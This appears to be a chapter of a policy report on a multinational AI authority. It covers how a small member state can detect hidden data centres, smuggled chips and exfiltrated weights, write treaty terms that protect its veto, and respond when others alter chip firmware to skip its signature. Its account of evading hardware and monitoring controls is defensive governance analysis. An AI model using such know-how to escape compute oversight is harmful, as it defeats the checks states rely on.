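AI agents cannot copy chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, not including the facilities to house them. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would draw about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Divided among 20 million H100-equivalents, that is 1.5 kilowatts each, so 100,000 would need 150 megawatts. A builder has to find a supplier for the chips and a source for the electricity, and D can look for signs of a parallel system in both.

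### Looking for the building

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding capacity that is already hidden. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the computation needed for a violation falls, because a small data centre looks much like any other building.

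According to one analysis of satellite images, the visible signs of a computing site disappear quickly as the site gets smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and typically has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The machines fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where such equipment is conspicuous. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

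In a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, an image classifier recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their detection limit of 10,000 H100s rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume at first that the operator is not hiding anything. If it is, they think even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

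Other methods have different weaknesses.

| Method | What it can reveal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity records | A large load that hardly varies between day and night | The site has its own generators, or resembles a smelter or cryptocurrency mine |
| Aerial photography | Finer detail than satellites give, from more angles | The state refuses access to its airspace |
| Interception of network traffic | Large transfers of data to or from a site | Most traffic in a training run stays inside the building |
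| Vibration and noise sensors | Cooling machinery underground | Someone must already suspect the location |
| Inspection | The number and type of chips in a building | Nobody has declared or suspected the building |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | The purpose of a project as well as its location | A small site needs few staff |

Combining methods helps when their failures are independent. A warehouse that looks ordinary from above may still have an extraordinary electricity bill.

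D can roughly estimate how long it can rely on satellites from the 10,000-chip limit and the rate at which requirements are falling. If requirements fall threefold each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today will need fewer than 10,000 after about 2.1 years. At the two ends of Ho and colleagues' range, this would take 1.4 or 3.9 years.

The builder may not have to wait that long. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, could carry out one large run over a network. Twenty such sites would equal the example authority, and each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. An agreement banning large runs would give violators a reason to spread them out. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

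### Following the chips

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. Every chip passes through a narrow supply chain and counts towards the total wherever someone installs it. Aarne and Petrie's registry would cover unkeyed chips, data centres, chip factories and some manufacturing equipment, with random inspections of each. An inspector at an unkeyed data centre would check that the registered chips were there and that nobody had connected them into an unregistered cluster.

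A registry that starts after chips have already been sold will be missing some of them. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million out of 20.2 million chips. (Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would leave about a million unaccounted for, which is ten times the capacity of the example authority. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't necessarily reveal where they are.

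American export controls are the best test so far of whether a determined government can keep track of new chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because the share of smuggling that gets detected is uncertain, and the model allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Even the low estimate of 290,000 is almost three times the capacity of the example authority, and the United States had the legal power and a strong motive to prevent the smuggling.

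The same cases show which records can expose a loss. News reports said that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own checks found about 86,000 at its sites. Like the registry sum, the difference of about 50,000 shows that chips are missing but not where they are or whether anyone broke the law. Customs records can also be compared. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, used trade records to identify 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips. They were worth only about $13.4 million, and the group says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

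None of these records would reveal rented capacity, since rented chips stay with their registered owner. To detect it, D needs reports from cloud companies on who is using large clusters. D would have few companies to ask. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But all five are American, so D would depend on the United States to require the reports.

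Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to make some unkeyed capacity less dangerous without banning it. Operators would connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, which involves sending short pieces of text, but could not efficiently join a large training run, which requires chips to exchange far more data. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables, but not access to the owner's code.

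### Signs a small state could check itself

If D is a small country, it may have no satellites and few intelligence officers. The MIRI team acknowledges that monitoring costs burden small states most, and proposes that members share intelligence and carry out inspections within 24 hours of a credible concern. Aarne and Petrie expect national agencies to look for front companies, converted factories and researchers who suddenly change their habits. But if the parallel system belongs to D's own partners, the agencies with the best information may not want to share it.

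D can begin with public sources. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to find data centres containing about 15 per cent of the world's AI chips, and it looked only for large centres. D could pay for a similar search of the other members' territory.

The authority's own records may be more revealing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs what its chips have done and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. D can also use the accounts in the opposite direction. The keyed hardware supplies at most

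100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 216 million chip-hours

in a quarter. If the authority releases a model that D's engineers think took 400 million chip-hours to train, and the log for that quarter shows one approved run of 150 million, most of the work must have happened earlier or elsewhere. Engineers' estimates of this kind are rough, so a small discrepancy means little. A new model with no approved run behind it would be much harder to explain.

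A steady fall in requests is a weaker sign. It could mean that the authority's researchers have moved to another system, or that they have run out of money. D should ask what the researchers are working on and which machines they are using.

### Copies of the weights

None of these searches is likely to find a copied model. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can often run on a single server or rack, and adapting it to a new purpose takes a small fraction of the original computation, so the whole system could fit in an office building. A contractor that kept the weights after one lawful decryption would not need D's key share again.

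D therefore has to concentrate on stopping the copy from leaving. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep the weights inside one data centre with strong security and to monitor that centre closely. The size of the file helps, because a model with a trillion parameters stored in eight bits each takes up about a terabyte. Sending it out at a billion bits a second would take a little over two hours, but if the only outgoing connection were limited to a million bits a second, it would take about three months. Text compresses well and needs little capacity, so a slow connection might still serve a small number of users, though a popular service would need more.

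The limit has to be built into equipment that the contractor cannot reconfigure. It would not stop someone from carrying a disk out, so guards answerable to more than one member would have to search everyone who leaves the machine room.

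## Writing treaty terms and responding to a bypass

Most of the checks depend on rights that someone has to grant. Guards need the right to search people leaving a machine room, inspectors need permission to enter, and engineers need the source code. State D gets these rights from the treaty that founded the authority, but the same treaty can also end D's veto without any tampering.

Suppose the chips accept new firmware only with all five states' signatures, but the treaty lets four members adopt "technical changes" and obliges every member to help carry them out. Every member but D votes for a new key list format with room for only four keys. The chips still need D's signature on the update, but D now has a legal duty to provide it. If D refuses, the others can accuse it of breaking the treaty and buy chips that don't require its key.

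The label "maintenance" or "urgent" would have worked as well as "technical". Negotiators need such categories because no government wants to ratify a treaty amendment every time a cooling program needs a correction. For D, the important question is who decides which category a change belongs to.

### Amendments and technical changes in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, provides two procedures for changing the treaty. One is amendment, which needs a special conference. The conference meets only if a third of the members support holding it, and they have 30 days from the text's circulation to say so. The amendment passes if a majority of all members vote for it and none votes against. It binds all members 30 days after every state that voted for it has ratified it. Each state therefore has a veto, but has to attend and vote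 no to use it. An amendment can bind a state that abstained and never ratified it.

A quicker procedure covers changes to the annexes that are "related only to matters of an administrative or technical nature".

1. A state sends its proposal to the director-general of the organisation that runs the convention, who passes it to all members.
2. The director-general has 60 days to assess the consequences.
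3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council, which has 41 members, recommends adoption or rejection. It also considers whether the change really is administrative or technical.
4. If no state objects within another 90 days, the recommendation stands.
5. If one state objects, all members decide at their next conference, including on whether the change qualifies for this procedure.
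6. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it.

If no state objects, the change takes about a year at most. One objection moves the decision to the conference but does not block the change. The conference first seeks consensus and can then decide by two thirds of those voting. If an authority of five states copied this procedure, two thirds would mean four votes, so the other four could outvote D both on the change and on whether it was technical.

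Members first changed the list of chemicals this way after a Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) reproduces the decisions. On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents. Going by the documents' dates, the director-general took 59 of the 60 days allowed and the Council took all 90 of its days. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* reports that Russia objected on 10 April 2019, four days before its own 90 days ran out, and called the proposal scientifically substandard. The association also reports that Russian diplomats had earlier called it politically motivated.

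Russia also had a rival five-part proposal. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) recounts that the Council did not recommend it because members disagreed about the fifth part. Russia offered to merge the two proposals, but the sponsors of the first refused. In September Russia dropped the fifth part, and on 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. They took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first submission. Russia's objection had delayed the first proposal by about eight months and probably helped Russia win acceptance for most of its own proposal.

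The title of the first decision begins "Technical change", although the decision followed an attempted assassination and placed new duties to declare and inspect on states that work with these agents. This didn't require a loose reading of "technical", because Article XV sends every change to the chemicals list through the quicker procedure. If the authority's key list were in a treaty annex, a similar clause could let four states rewrite it. But the convention's negotiators also excluded some passages from the quicker procedure, including the rules for challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another. D can ask for the key list to be excluded in the same way.

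### The European Union's use of Article 122

The European Union froze the Russian central bank's assets in 2022. SIEPS (2025), a Swedish institute for European policy studies, explains that all 27 member states had to agree every six months to extend the freeze, so any one of them could have ended it. On 12 December 2025, the Council, which represents the member governments, also used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to prohibit transfers of the assets. Article 122 covers measures suited to the economic situation and requires only a qualified majority, normally 55 per cent of the states with 65 per cent of the population. NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025) reports that ambassadors agreed on the revised text and began a written vote that was to finish by 12 December.

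The Council of the European Union argued in *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) that stopping the transfer was legally an economic measure. It reasoned that if Russia recovered the money, it would probably spend it on the war and on sabotage and other hostile acts inside the EU. These acts would disrupt the economy, and a longer war would require more public spending. The Council cited growth in 2022 and 2023 that was 1.9 percentage points a year below forecast in the median member state, and more than €365 billion in government support against high energy prices. The European Commission argued that the measure complemented the existing sanctions because it had a different aim.

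SIEPS notes that the first article carefully describes the measures as "exceptional and temporary". But they end only when Russia has stopped the war, paid reparations and ceased to pose a serious economic risk. Previously the freeze lapsed unless every state renewed it. Hungary kept its vote on sanctions, but a refusal by Hungary or any other single state would no longer release the assets.

On 9 March 2026, Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul the regulation. According to *Необъяснимые заморозки*, an article in the Russian business newspaper Коммерсантъ, Hungary argued that there was no sudden crisis of the kind Article 122 requires, no direct link between the measure and the EU's economic situation, and no time limit. It also argued that the regulation was really a sanction, which needed unanimity. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) similarly argues that the freeze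 is still mainly foreign policy and exceeds the powers the members gave the EU.

The majority had a serious reason to act, since one government could otherwise have released about €200 billion to a state at war with the EU's neighbour. D should expect the other members to have serious reasons too. Its veto matters most when they badly want to go ahead, which is also when they will look hardest for another legal basis.

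No court appears to have ruled on the regulation itself by mid-November 2026. In a separate case brought by Russia's central bank, an EU court allowed 12 member states to support the Council, according to РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026). Hungary has since changed government. РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по финансированию ВСУ* (2026) reports that it withdrew two related cases, but those concerned military aid. The EU has also agreed a €90 billion loan to Ukraine secured by the frozen assets, so the decision would now be harder to reverse. An AI authority's decision could become hard to reverse much faster, because a model might be finished before a tribunal ruled that its training had needed D's signature.

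Hungary had already lost a different case in September. In May 2024 it had abstained from a decision on allocating the profits from the frozen assets, and a committee then barred it from voting on the first payment because of that abstention (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). *EU Court has dismissed claim by previous Hungarian government* reports that the General Court dismissed Hungary's complaint because the payment was a strategic foreign-policy choice, which the court had no power to review. Classifying a measure as foreign policy can preserve a state's veto but prevent it from challenging the measure in court, so D needs a treaty that protects both the veto and access to judicial review.

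### Terms that D would want

A treaty that lists only the most important decisions leaves everything else to the ordinary voting rule. In Forethought's proposal, "major decisions" require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Its examples include the model's goals, the release of weights and deployment, but not changes to the kill switches or the encryption of the weights. If those changes counted as ordinary decisions, the United States could make them alone with its 52 per cent of the votes. The proposal is a sketch, and its examples may not be complete, but D should not leave the status of these changes to interpretation.

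The following terms would suit the example authority. The periods are suggestions.

| Term in plain words | Cost in speed |
|---|---|
| The protected components are the checking code, the key list, the definition of a large run, the start-up code, and every step in writing, building, signing and installing updates. Anything else that could let a large run start without all five signatures is also protected. | A day or two to sort the changes in each release |
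| Nobody may change a protected component, or this definition, without every member's written consent. Silence and abstention are not consent. No clause on emergencies or technical changes overrides this. | As long as the slowest government takes, possibly without limit |
| If a member explains in writing how a change could affect a protected component, that change needs every member's consent until all agree otherwise. | Any member can hold up an ordinary repair |
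| Members receive the source code and the finished file 60 days before a protected change and 7 days before any other. | 60 days or 7 days for each release |
| Inspectors may enter any site within 24 hours, open any machine, and copy its firmware and records. | A few hours for the machines they open |
| If a check fails, operators stop all large runs within 24 hours. They restart when a new random sample passes the agreed tests. | Days or weeks, even for a false alarm |
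| These terms cover every computer that the authority, a member or a contractor uses for a large run, and any later body that takes over the work. | Weeks or months of testing before a new site or supplier can start |
| A tribunal can decide any dispute about these terms, including one that involves security policy. The old version stays in use until it rules. | Probably months |

The third term reverses the convention's rule, under which the membership decides whether a change is technical. The other states will point out that D could use it to delay a network card repair for unrelated reasons. Requiring D to explain its objection in writing helps a little, because developers can then separate the disputed part and install the rest. D could also promise to answer every proposal within 30 days. But if a majority could overrule D's explanation, the four states would again decide what D's veto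 covers.

A false alarm that stopped 100,000 chips for a week would cost $33.6 million at $2 an hour for each chip. If restarting needed every member's consent, one state could prolong the halt for as long as it liked, so it is better to make restarting depend on passing agreed tests. Those tests must also be a protected component, or a majority could make them easier to pass.

If the treaty covers contractors and later bodies and makes no exception for "voluntary joint projects", members cannot bypass a veto the way WTO members did with their appeals.

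### What D can do after finding a bypass

Suppose D's inspectors find that the firmware on 40 chips no longer checks for D's signature. Refusing to sign the next run will not stop it, since those chips can start without D's signature. D should still refuse in writing, because signing would let the other states claim that it had consented. Withholding D's key share is the only step that might still stop the run, provided nobody has kept the rebuilt key or a decrypted copy of what it protects.

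D also can't rely on a remedy that works through the altered firmware. Whoever removed the signature check may also have disabled the stop list and any kill switches. Even an attestation that the chips are running the agreed version again may be false. D needs measurements from its own equipment and remedies it can apply from outside.

D should secure the evidence before it complains, because the operators could restore the agreed firmware overnight. Its inspectors should copy the firmware from several machines in front of witnesses from another state and send the copies home. The best evidence would be an altered file with a valid signature from the update authority. The authority could hardly call that file a forgery, though its signers might say that someone had deceived them. D can publish the signature and the hashes while withholding details that would help others start unauthorised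 runs.

| Remedy | How soon it could affect a run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Demand a halt | Within hours | The operators may refuse, or call the change a fault |
| Publish the evidence | Days or weeks | Governments may not care about the exposure |
| Cut the power to chips on D's territory | Minutes | Chips elsewhere keep working |
| Recall staff | Days or weeks | The others may replace them, or the staff may stay |
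| Withhold chips or materials | Months | The authority can keep using what it has |
| Leave the agreement | Possibly never | D loses its right to inspect |

If D hosts 20,000 of the 100,000 chips and switches them off, a 90-day run would take about 112 days on the remaining 80,000, assuming the work could be redistributed without loss. That gives D about three more weeks to negotiate but does not restore its veto. Withholding new chips would not affect the current run, but it could deprive the authority of its next generation of hardware.

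Forethought describes similar forms of pressure, such as countries in the semiconductor supply chain refusing to supply chips or lithography machines, banning their citizens from working on a project, or closing their markets to its products. It also mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. It discusses these as threats that might persuade the United States to join an international project, not as remedies for a breach, and concedes that many seem unlikely today. A small state without a chip industry could make few of these threats. It might instead agree with a better-placed state, before either joins, that both will withhold supplies if anyone bypasses either one's veto.

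The treaty should expressly permit these responses. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state specially affected by a material breach may suspend a treaty between itself and the state responsible. But the members could spend months arguing about whether a firmware change was a material breach. If D had promised uninterrupted electricity, other members could also accuse it of breaching the treaty when it cut the power. A clause that suspends that promise after a failed check would avoid this.

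D should keep control of whatever it intends to withhold. While it is in force, Regulation 2025/2600 bars Russia from enforcing in the EU any judgment or arbitral award it obtains over the transfer ban. Although D would be a treaty partner and not a state under sanctions, it would face a similar difficulty if its only security were a deposit in the host state.

### How early D has to find it

Aarne and Petrie assume that states can deter attacks they can detect, because they can retaliate. They also model when a state would gain by abandoning an agreement first. The model has two blocs, and defecting does not pay if

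V × s × p < 1

Here V is the value of winning the race that follows, relative to a value of 1 for keeping the agreement. The chance that the race avoids catastrophe is *s*, and *p* is the first defector's chance of winning. With their values of 1.5 for V and 0.9 for *s*, the limit on *p* is

1 / (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74

A bloc that puts its chance of winning below 74 per cent is better off keeping the agreement. This threshold depends heavily on the two assumed values.

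| Value of winning | Limit on *p* if *s* = 0.9 | Limit on *p* if *s* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.93 | Defection never pays |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

If a government thinks winning is worth three times as much as the agreement, and puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 0.9, even an equal chance of winning is enough to tempt it. It will act on its own estimates, which may be too optimistic. Aarne and Petrie list the model's simple payoffs and all-or-nothing choices among its limitations.

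Early detection matters because a secret head start raises *p*, the defector's chance of winning. Suppose, for illustration, that two equal blocs each begin with a chance of 0.5 and that every month of undetected work adds 0.04 to the defector's chance. With Aarne and Petrie's values, defection becomes worthwhile after about six months. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, it becomes worthwhile after about six weeks. The head start lasts until the other bloc has its own chips working, so time spent debating the evidence adds to it. Waiting six months for a tribunal could be enough on its own to make defection worthwhile.

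The model assumes two rival blocs, which seriously limits how well it applies to D. If A, B, C and E bypass D's veto together, they may have no rival to race against, and D's discovery of the bypass might barely reduce their chance of success. The model is more encouraging for D if at least one other member would also be harmed by the bypass and could quickly resume its own AI programme. D should identify that member before joining and, if it later finds evidence of a bypass, share it with that member's government first.
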